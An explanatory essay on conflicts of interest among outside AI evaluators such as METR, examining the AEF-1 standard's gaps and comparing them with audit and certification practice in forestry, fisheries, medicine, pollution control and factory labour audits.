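The accreditation body ASI oversees forest certifiers and can suspend them. AI evaluators have no equivalent body, so each one decides for itself whether it is independent enough to assess a developer. More now depends on that judgement. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persisted about the field's independence.

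### How much testing outsiders do

A 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, gives a first measure of evaluators' dependence on developers. It draws on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests behind its release. The researchers examined 75 public cards for frontier models. They traced every evaluation in the cards to the organisation responsible and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, developers ran 68 percent themselves, leaving roughly 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card.

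The same few outside evaluators work with different developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Most of their funding comes from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments. A few names would recur by luck in a field this small, so the researchers compared the pattern with what chance would produce and found that the actual funding was significantly more concentrated.

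Using the same evaluator repeatedly can help, since a team that has tested three models will probably do better on the fourth. Shared funders are more worrying. If two evaluators rely on the same donor, a developer that hires both gets a less independent second opinion than it appears to, and checks on several developers could weaken at once if the donor changes its mind.

The map shows only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so the real number of ties could be higher. It also omits outside tests that developers left out of their cards, and most tests that outsiders ran after release. The 68 percent therefore describes only the testing that developers report, which probably includes a larger share of internal tests than testing as a whole. Counting tests also gives a benchmark run in an afternoon the same weight as an investigation that took months.

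### METR's friends, tokens and donors

A map of funders also leaves out ties through friendships and careers. METR's ties of this kind are the best documented, largely because it has published some of the information itself. METR, a nonprofit with about 35 staff, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators "such as METR" the kind of access that employees have, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The article's main evidence is METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem.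 Under the rules for financial audits, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges suspects that the same rules would require METR to do so.

METR's disclosure establishes that its staff have personal ties to AI companies and that METR considers those ties strong, but not how many people have them, with which companies, or whether those people worked on the assessment in question. A university friend in the developer's sales department matters much less than a partner on the team whose model is being tested. METR could protect its staff's privacy and still tell readers more, for example by stating how many of a report's assessors have a partner, relative or close friend at the company, and whether any of those assessors had a final say over the conclusions.

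METR runs on donations and doesn't accept cash from developers for its assessments, but it accepts free tokens, the units of text in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges values these tokens in the millions of dollars and argues that an evaluator that takes them isn't financially independent. Some free tokens seem harmless, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and charging for that would make testing more expensive. But METR says on its website that it uses developers' tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so they support its other work too. Losing them would hurt METR, though how much depends on what share of its computing they cover.

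The ties through donors are less direct and harder to judge. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main source of grants to AI nonprofits, and Gyges describes its primary funders as investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees once held prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut the direct financial tie, but notes that it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

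The tie can matter even if nobody has made such an arrangement. METR's managers can presumably work out where their next large grant is likely to come from, and the mapping study suggests that they have few alternatives. It's less obvious which way this would push them. Donors who own part of Anthropic would lose money if a damning report hurt the company. But many donors to this field give because they fear disasters from AI, and they may well prefer a damning report to a soothing one. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on evaluations, it argued that tests of AI capabilities were not on track for the role people expected them to play. It probably wouldn't have said so publicly if it wanted only reassurance.

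It can be hard to say which findings are favourable, as METR's largest recent assessment shows. Between mid-August and late October 2026, a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment and that its best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate. That estimate is a warning to people worried about runaway progress but good news for investors in a company preparing to sell shares to the public, so an assessor with a stake in Anthropic could have had a reason to overstate it.

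METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's inclusion of a paragraph unwelcome to Anthropic is some evidence of its independence, but one paragraph isn't enough to establish it.

Part of Gyges's complaint is really about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have legal powers that METR lacks. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR said in 2024 that it had never meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. Gyges blames METR for failing to correct Amodei. The 2024 statement would have been a good basis for a correction, but it describes METR less well now that METR publishes formal assessments of whole companies.

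Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The accountants would only need to understand who knows whom, who owns what and who worked on which report, not AI itself. The review would cost little compared with an assessment, and METR's critics would no longer have to take METR's word for how serious its ties are.

### The rest of the network

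METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, and in the first part of his critique Bak-Coleman traced the ties of the other members. He found that the same people appeared on several boards and staffs, and that much of the funding came from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the donor organisation Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a research institute with funding from the same movement. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

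Hedley's past job is a direct tie to a developer. Dattani's roles connect two evaluators, so they matter mainly when someone cites METR and Transluce as separate opinions. Bak-Coleman's diagrams combine both kinds of tie with donations and investments in one web. He calls the map incomplete, says he used AI extensively to build it, and asks readers to report mistakes. He also makes exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. The diagrams show that the network is close-knit, but so was forest certification in 1991, and a new field with a few hundred specialists could hardly avoid it.

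Bak-Coleman's better argument is a thought experiment in which the companies are BP and Shell, the donor is called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators are called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would accept that putting a charity between the oil money and the inspectors made the inspectors independent. The comparison is a little unfair, because many people went into AI evaluation out of alarm about the technology, and few people in oil-funded groups joined out of alarm about oil. Bak-Coleman anticipates this objection, and also the objection that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public must also find the evaluators credible.

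METR has accepted a test of that kind. Its conflict-of-interest policy asks staff to write down every potential conflict in full and then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is good because it covers any kind of tie, including ones that rule-writers didn't anticipate. Its weakness is that METR decides what the reasonable outsider would think. Gyges and Bak-Coleman are outsiders and both have less trust, although METR could answer that two critical bloggers aren't a fair sample of reasonable people. A panel of outsiders with no connection to the field could apply the same test more convincingly.

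The evaluators have mostly replied by pointing to their policies. After the first essay, some people involved in the forum's work contacted Bak-Coleman and referred him to AEF-1. On its website, METR gives accuracy and impartiality the highest priority and promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research also describes a conflict policy and says it hopes the field will model itself on larger, better-established industries.

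### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for a particular evaluation. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were among the first to adopt AEF-1.

The clause on control reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the developer whose model is being tested. The clause plainly excludes a subsidiary of the developer, or an evaluator whose board the developer appoints. It is less clear whether it excludes an evaluator that gets 70 percent of its income from the developer. That developer would own no shares and have no seat on the board, but it could put the evaluator out of business by hiring another one, and most people would call that financial control.

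The forum's open letter of September 2026 is more specific about payment. It bans rewards that depend on the findings, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. An ordinary fee is compatible with the letter, and so are METR's tokens, as long as METR receives them whatever it concludes. A job offer is harder to classify. It is a reward that depends on the findings if the company would make it only after a favorable report, but no company would admit to that condition.

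The disclosure clause requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Numbered questions then cover particular ties, including whether the developer's competitors hold shares in the evaluator and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Most of the dispute with Bak-Coleman is about how the broad duty to disclose relates to these narrower questions.

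The letter demands that evaluators keep full control of what they write. Practice varies, even within one organisation. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR explained this in a note at the top, which met any reasonable duty of disclosure. But an evaluator that can only reject its client's edits has a veto, which is less than full control. Few evaluators would abandon a joint text over one softened adjective, yet many such edits can change a summary considerably. For the longer assessment two months later, Anthropic could remove confidential material, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so.

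Evaluators wrote AEF-1 and apply it to themselves. Certifiers also drafted much of FSC's standard, but other groups then added demands, and FSC's staff checked the certifiers' work before approving anyone. No one inspects an evaluator's AEF-1 checklist in this way. The main safeguard is that evaluators publish their answers, so an outsider like Bak-Coleman can compare them with the facts.

### Do the loopholes exist?

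Bak-Coleman's central claim in the second part of his critique is that no specific question in the checklist would catch the conflicts in his story about the evaluator and his sister. That seems right about the checklist, but it doesn't follow that an evaluator in that position would comply with AEF-1. Its broad clause requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a job offer from the company under assessment is one on any ordinary reading.

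Bak-Coleman's first example is past and future jobs. The employment question on the AEF-1 checklist is in the present tense, so someone who recently left the developer can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found that Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI for METR and was then credited for "Evaluations and infrastructure" on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, among others. The report's checklist didn't mention his previous job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

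The past jobs in these two cases were public, and neither case shows that anyone slanted a result. A former employee could also be biased against the company, depending on how the job ended. But this is still a gap, because readers of the checklist would have wanted to know about these jobs. Hewitt's case also raises what accountants call self-review, where someone assesses a product they helped prepare, although Hewitt's earlier work was on a different risk.

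The clearest example comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR's checklist recorded "No" on simultaneous employment, which was correct because talks aren't employment. METR disclosed the talks under its general duty, in the section of its report that Bak-Coleman cites. This counts in METR's favour, but it also shows that the checklist question isn't enough to reveal such conflicts, since a less scrupulous evaluator could give the same answer without mentioning the talks.

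Disclosure may also be too weak for this case. Once readers know that an assessor was hoping for a job at the company, they can trust the report less, but they can't work out which sentences to distrust. A rule that assessors step aside when job talks begin would have cost METR one person on one project. (With a team equal to two and a half full-time people, admittedly, that might have been a large part of it.)

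Bak-Coleman also criticizes the control clause for mentioning only the developer under test. Read literally, it would let Anthropic control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them, but the investment alone wouldn't breach the control clause. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

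When a developer's rival owns a stake in its evaluator, the rival has conflicting incentives. Goodfire's investor might welcome a report that embarrassed OpenAI. But every developer has an interest in lenient evaluators, since the same methods may later be used on its own models. OpenAI has the most to fear from a hostile assessor and still chose Goodfire, so it presumably judged the risk of sabotage to be small.

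The gap in the wording looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice. AEF-1's employment question already covers "direct competitors", and adding those two words to the control clause would close the gap. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter comes close to doing this, because its limits on ownership, governance and other business refer to frontier companies in the plural. Those limits would exclude an evaluator controlled by a rival developer, but probably not one in which a rival holds a small stake, because a minority investor doesn't own the company in the usual sense. The letter gives no percentage threshold for ownership and would be more useful with one.

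Family ties are the third gap. AEF-1 considers direct shareholdings by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, but these categories exclude the sister in Bak-Coleman's story, as well as parents, friends and former colleagues. A sibling who runs the company under assessment is a bigger conflict than a spouse with a few hundred shares in it. Asking evaluators about close relatives in senior or relevant jobs would identify this conflict without requiring them to list their friends, which would be absurd.

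Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors to evaluators hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters most for nonprofits such as METR, whose donors' wealth may come from those companies. Evaluators could ask large donors whether they hold a significant stake in a frontier developer and publish the yes-or-no answer. Some donors would refuse, and evaluators could lose funding that is hard to replace in a field with few funders. But an evaluator would learn something useful about a donor who withdrew a grant to avoid answering.

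His remaining complaint is that AEF-1 can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back. This is true of any disclosure rule, because the worry depends on who controls access, which a better checklist won't change.

### How medicine and journals handle the same ties

Bak-Coleman draws his comparison from biomedical research, where industry money has a long record of skewing results. The Cochrane review he links to found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies reached conclusions favourable to the product more often than other studies did. Finding this took many studies, because such bias rarely shows in a single one. A similar comparison between AI evaluators with and without ties to developers may eventually be possible. Even the roughly 166 outside evaluations in the mapping study would be a weak basis for it, because developers chose which ones to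 cite.

Medical journals ask about competing interests over a period of time. PNAS, a general science journal, considers those from the 48 months before a paper was submitted. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors fits its whole policy on a page, which Bak-Coleman contrasts with AEF-1's 19 pages and 39 references, nearly all about AI. The comparison of length is somewhat unfair, because AEF-1 covers more than conflicts of interest. His criticism that AEF-1 sets no time period is much stronger, and adding one would take a single sentence.

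PNAS uses a 48-month period to decide what authors must declare. Counted back from December 2026, that period begins in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, so it would cover nearly everyone who has ever worked on a commercial chatbot. This is fine for disclosure, because a declaration excludes nobody, but using the same period to bar people from taking part would leave almost no one in the field eligible.

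The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology require more than disclosure from the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Relevant ties include those to a company whose drug or device competes with one under discussion, which is the same problem as Goodfire's, in another field. A panellist with a relevant tie can't vote on the recommendations it affects but can join the discussion, so the panel still has the specialist's knowledge.

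Disclosure works better in medicine than it can in AI. If a cardiologist declares a payment, readers can discount the paper and wait for another team to repeat the study. But other teams may be unable to repeat an evaluation that relied on a developer's internal records, which leaves readers who distrust the report without an alternative. AI evaluators therefore probably need to recuse themselves more often than scientific authors do, even though the field has fewer people to spare.

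Some evaluators' own staff seem to agree that disclosure isn't enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not every author endorses every claim. It proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, which would naturally include shares, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. It also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper is stricter about moves between industry and auditing than AEF-1, the standard that the evaluators' field had written for itself and published a month earlier.

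A cooling-off period can apply before someone assesses a former employer, or before an assessor joins a company they have assessed. The first weakens loyalty and allows some time for the person to sell old shares and for friendships to fade. The second reduces the temptation to write a favourable report in the hope of being hired. It removes nobody from the current pool of assessors, but it could deter people from becoming evaluators at all, particularly at nonprofit salaries. An evaluation organisation could reduce this deterrent by paying departing staff for part of the wait, as some financial firms do, if it could find the money.

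### What strict rules would cost

How many evaluators a bar excludes depends heavily on whether it covers ties to every frontier developer or only to the one under assessment. Suppose a hypothetical field has 60 qualified people. If 40 percent have recently worked for some frontier developer and 30 percent of the rest own shares in one, a bar on both kinds of ties to any frontier developer leaves about 25 people. If the figures for the developer under assessment are 15 percent and then 10 percent of the rest, a bar that covers only that developer leaves about 46.

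| Hypothetical pool | Bar on ties to any frontier developer | Bar on ties to the assessed developer only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified people | 60 | 60 |
| Left after the employment rule | 36 | 51 |
| Left after the equity rule | about 25 | about 46 |

If five developers each need a team of six at the same time, they need 30 people in total. The industry-wide bar leaves only 25, so one developer would go without a full team. The narrower bar leaves 46 people who could evaluate this developer, and most of the other 14 could evaluate one of its competitors.

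The industry-wide bar removes 21 people from the pool, but it also excludes assessors who hold shares in a rival and might want the company to look bad. It excludes people who spent years in the industry and absorbed its view of which risks matter, whichever company they worked for. The people left would come mostly from universities, government and neighbouring fields such as computer security. They would probably ask questions that insiders don't. But they would also know less about how developers train and monitor their models, and even an independent assessor is easy to mislead if they don't know which internal log to ask for.

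Under the narrower bar, somebody who left OpenAI a month ago could assess Anthropic while holding OpenAI shares. This is hard to defend to the public, and it would be awkward if a harsh report brought OpenAI new customers. The narrower bar also does little for the field's independence, because people could circulate among five companies, assessing each other's former colleagues.

A mixed rule looks better than either. Assessors can sell their shares but can't change their work history, so it makes sense to be strict about shares across the whole industry and to limit the employment rule to the company under assessment. In the example, the employment rule leaves 51 people, and an equity rule that excludes 30 percent of them leaves about 36. (The true figure would be lower, because the 51 include former staff of rival developers, who are more likely to own shares.) The pool would return to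 51 if everyone excluded by the equity rule sold their shares. Selling is difficult while a developer is privately held but gets much easier once it goes public, so the equity rule should exclude fewer people as more developers do so. Assessors who sell would still lose any future gains, which for early employees may be far more than an evaluator could pay them.

The cardiologists' rule would allow more teams from the same pool. Suppose each team of six needs only two people who are free of all the ties above, and only those two decide on the conclusions. The 60 people could then form ten teams, which would need 20 of the 25 untied people. The other four members of each team could run tests, explain the developer's systems and argue their case.

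This arrangement suits a guideline panel better than an AI evaluation. Panellists vote on published studies that every member can read. Evaluators exercise much of their judgement while doing the work, when they choose which tests to run and whether to follow up a strange transcript. By the time the members without ties vote on the conclusions, their colleagues have already selected most of what they will see. Those members would need to choose the tests themselves and re-examine a random sample of the transcripts their colleagues dismissed.

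## Who chooses the assessor and who pays

An assessor with no shares, relatives or former colleagues at a company still has a reason to please it if the company decides whether to hire them again, as most assessed companies do. A fishery that wants the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) label picks its own certifier and pays for the assessment, which the MSC estimates at between $15,000 and $120,000 in most cases. A pass brings the certifier more work, because a certified fishery needs annual audits and eventually a full reassessment. Christian, Ainley and colleagues (2013), in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, argue that fisheries prefer certifiers who are likely to pass them, and *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) warned of a similar conflict of interest. Several of Christian's co-authors worked for groups that had challenged MSC certificates,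 so they weren't neutral, but the incentive follows from the terms of the contract.

A certifier can be lenient without lying. To pass the Marine Stewardship Council's standard, a fishery must score at least 60 out of 100 on every indicator and average at least 80 on each of three principles. If the evidence about damage to the seabed is patchy, one certifier might give 82 and another 78, and both could defend their scores. But a certifier can demand improvements within five years if a score is below 80, so the fishery has good reason to prefer the first certifier.

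### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an assessor earns a yearly fee of 100 from one client, and each year the client has a 90 percent chance of renewing the contract. Leaving aside interest and the cost of the work, the fees the assessor can expect, including this year's, add up to

100 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.9² × 100 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000.

If an adverse report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50 percent, and relations go back to normal if the client stays, the assessor can expect

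100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600.

Candour therefore costs the assessor 400, or four years' fees. The client doesn't have to threaten the assessor, who can work this out alone. Candour costs more when clients usually renew. If the normal chance of renewal were 80 percent, the relationship would be worth only 500, and the same drop to 50 percent would cost 150.

If an outside body assigns the assessor and ignores this year's findings when it makes next year's assignments, the chance of renewal is 90 percent after either report. Both reports are then worth 1,000, so the gap disappears without the assessor having to earn less or lose the client sooner.

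The alternative is to leave the choice with the client and punish false reports. The expected penalty has to be at least the 400 that a false report saves. If only one false report in ten is detected, the penalty has to be 4,000, or forty years' fees. Losing the client isn't enough, because its future fees are worth only 900. Losing accreditation might be enough if the assessor has enough other clients. With five clients like this one, it would forfeit 4,500 in future fees, but with four it would forfeit 3,600 and still gain on average from the false report. A forest certifier with hundreds of clients is far above that threshold. An AI evaluator has no accreditation to lose at present, and even with one it would be close to the threshold, because it would have only a handful of frontier developers as clients.

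These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that an adverse report lowers the chance of renewal to 50 percent. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims may prefer an evaluator known for harsh reports, since praise from a lenient one persuades few people. If the chance of renewal fell only to 85 percent, candour would cost half a year's fee, which a conscientious assessor could accept. So we can't tell from this arithmetic how badly assessors behave when their clients choose them.

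### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should choose and pay assessors comes from India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants used to hire and pay the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator tested a different arrangement.

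The old system had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Textile plants were the most common kind in the trial, and a proper audit of one cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants in the control group paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

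The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

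Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but repeat measurements found 59 percent over the limit. Suspiciously, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

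The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come just from better firms volunteering for the trial. Firms that had been misreporting could report accurately when they had an incentive to.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This estimate is less certain than the change in reporting because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group. It shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against extreme violations. When its inspectors found pollution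 at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for plants just over the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them, so honest AI evaluations could have little effect on developers if nobody acts on the results.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show whether random assignment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, even if someone repeats their measurements. The fee also has to cover an honest audit, which the renewal arithmetic leaves out. Travelling to a plant and analysing the samples cost an auditor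 about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checked could keep the difference. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers didn't randomise that part.

The regulator later adopted much of the package across the state. Software has assigned auditors at random since March 2015, so neither officials nor auditors have any say, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's authors belong. Plants still pay, but at a fixed rate. Academic auditors also recheck the work under the revised scheme, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial. 3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual local politics: a court had imposed the audits, residents were campaigning against pollution,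 and all sides agreed that the system was failing. AI developers may be much more content with how they choose evaluators now. It is also uncertain how long the gains will last, since Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements could eventually collude with the auditors.

### Who pays for factory audits

Who pays appears to matter less in audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing firm at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did (5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). They also reported 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

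Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time and accounted for factories' tendency to improve between audits, so lasting differences between good and bad factories can't explain the results. But the study wasn't an experiment, so a factory might have offered to pay for its own audit just when it had fixed its problems, which would make auditors look lenient when they weren't.

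An 8 percent difference is small compared with Gujarat's, though the two studies measure different things. Repeat readings in Gujarat revealed what auditors had concealed, whereas the factory study only compares auditors with each other, so it can't detect violations that all of them missed. Foreign buyers also use these audits to manage their suppliers, whoever pays, which probably limits how far an auditor will go to please a factory. And a count of violations gives a missing notice the same weight as a locked fire exit, so leaving out the locked exit would hardly change the average. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified it.

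Training mattered about as much as payment. Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses reported roughly one more violation per audit. An AI evaluator with inexperienced staff and no financial ties to the developer could therefore miss more than a well-trained one that the developer pays.

Short and colleagues also cite earlier research in which auditors were more lax when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services. The finding on competition is a concern for AI, where nearly everyone wants more evaluators. If developers keep the right to choose their evaluator, a larger pool gives them more chances to find a lenient one.

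They suggest countering familiarity by rotating individual auditors, which lets a company keep the same auditing firm. Managers at auditing firms told them that returning auditors cost less because they already know the site and its staff, and so work faster. The saving is probably greater in AI, where a team may need weeks to learn a developer's internal systems. A small evaluator may also not have a second team to send.

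### Assigned certifiers in the cocoa trade

Rainforest Alliance, which runs a sustainability certification programme, has also tried assigning assessors. *Measures to Strengthen the Cocoa Sector* announced that from 2020 the organisation would allocate certifiers to cocoa farming groups in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. A standard cost model would guide the price of an audit. Groups would pay before the audit, so they couldn't withhold payment after a bad result. They would know only roughly when the auditors were coming.

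The Rainforest Alliance sent the better-performing certifiers to the groups with the highest risk, where the scheme most needs their skill, whereas Gujarat's regulator drew lots. A lottery wastes some of that skill, but outsiders can verify that nobody rigged it. A body that picks assessors by judgement can quietly stop picking those who cause it trouble.

Rainforest Alliance's *Moving the Strengthened Cocoa Assurance Plan to Phase 3* reports that more groups failed to gain certification after the change, and that certifiers found more problems with child labour, traceability and farming in protected forests. The organisation was judging its own programme, and it had also introduced satellite-based maps of deforestation risk and extra monitoring visits, so assignment may explain only part of these results. Still, it was willing to accept less certified cocoa in the short term, and told prospective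 buyers so.

Certifiers still compete for audits. Rainforest Alliance's *Farm and Supply Chain Certification in Cocoa in West and Central Africa* (2026), a policy published in June and binding from 1 October, requires them to itemise their costs in their offers to farming groups. This makes it harder to hide a price too low to cover a real audit. But a group that is free to compare offers can still favour the certifier it finds most agreeable.

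### The standard setter's share of sales

A standard setter can benefit from lenient assessments even if it never carries one out. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) charges companies for using its logo on certified seafood, so its income grows with the amount of labelled fish, though it gets nothing from the fees that fisheries pay certifiers. Christian and colleagues report that the logo licence fees rose from 7 percent of the MSC's budget in 2006 to 49.4 percent in 2011. In the year to March 2026, they supplied about £34 million of its £36.9 million income, or 93.2 percent, according to its *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026).

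If a fishery that accounted for a tenth of the licence fees had lost its certificate, the MSC would have lost 0.7 percent of its budget in 2006 and about 5 percent in 2011. Today it would lose over 9 percent of its income, roughly twice what it spends on its fund for fisheries research and improvements.

WWF, which helped found the MSC, made a similar criticism in a leaked report. SeafoodSource's *Leaked WWF report levels harsh criticism of MSC* quotes the report as saying that "circumstantial evidence is accumulating" of a conflict between the MSC's licence fee, which is 0.5 percent of wholesale value, and its role as an impartial standard setter. The evidence does seem circumstantial, because licence income and disputed certificates could have grown together for another reason, such as demand from retailers. Walmart agreed in 2006 to buy all its wild-caught fish from certified fisheries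 by 2011, and Christian and colleagues say this put pressure on the MSC to certify large fisheries faster.

The MSC doesn't decide which fisheries pass, so its income could affect the results mainly through the standard and the rules for interpreting it. A separate board oversees licensing and fees, but that board's chair is also an MSC trustee, and the chair of the trustees and the chief executive both sit on it. Donations now make up less than 2 percent of the MSC's income, so no foundation can dictate the standard by threatening to withdraw a grant. A standard setter could stay independent of donors and avoid a bias toward passing applicants by charging every applicant the same fee, pass or fail, although this would discourage fisheries that weren't sure of passing.

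A similar licence fee would distort an AI standard more. A standard setter funded by fees for a frontier-model label would have perhaps five customers, and failing one could cost it a fifth of its income.

### How AI evaluators cover their costs

AI evaluators depend on some mixture of grants, payments from developers and free use of the models they test. METR, for example, relies on donations and free tokens. The map of who funds evaluations shows that some other evaluators take money from developers they help to assess.

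SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It discloses in every public report whether it received money, and it never agrees to payment that depends on the results. Readers can therefore see whether SecureBio was paid for a particular assessment, which is more useful than a list of donors on a website. SecureBio doesn't explain how it decides which companies should pay. This would be useful to know, since one developer might pay because its assessment was expensive and another because it had offered.

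An evaluator that charges developers only enough to recover its costs makes no profit from renewing a contract, but it is still under pressure to keep the client. Most of its costs are salaries, so if a developer that covers the pay of six people leaves, the evaluator must find other money or dismiss them. Its managers may care about that more than they would about a lost bonus. Reserves of, say, a year's running costs would help, but donors often dislike giving money that will sit in a bank.

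Philanthropic funding replaces the developer's fee, but it can make an evaluator depend on the donor in a similar way. The evaluator may learn which findings make a grant more likely to be renewed. This pressure is weaker when the grant lasts several years and the donor has no commercial interest in the result, but few donors to AI evaluation are indisputably free of such an interest.

An unpaid evaluator can still fear that the developer will replace it. Anthropic paid METR nothing for the October assessment but still decided whether METR could do it. If Anthropic chose someone else next time, METR would lose the work that makes it influential and probably some of its appeal to donors. Paying evaluators from another source therefore only partly solves the problem if developers still choose them.

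### A pooled fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose in Tech Policy Press that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. They say this is close to what large listed American companies pay for their financial audits. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

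Five such companies would contribute between $50 million and $250 million a year. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including salary, computing and overheads (an invented but fairly generous figure), 60 evaluators would cost $30 million, enough for two teams of six at each of five developers. Even the smallest version of the fund could pay for that, and it would probably run out of evaluators to hire before it ran out of money.

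Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contributions. A developer that rents its computing may spend little capital and so owe almost nothing, while a rival with its own data centres pays in full. The companies would also have to agree on how much of a data centre is for general-purpose AI. Total spending on computing, whether rented or owned, would be fairer and harder to manipulate.

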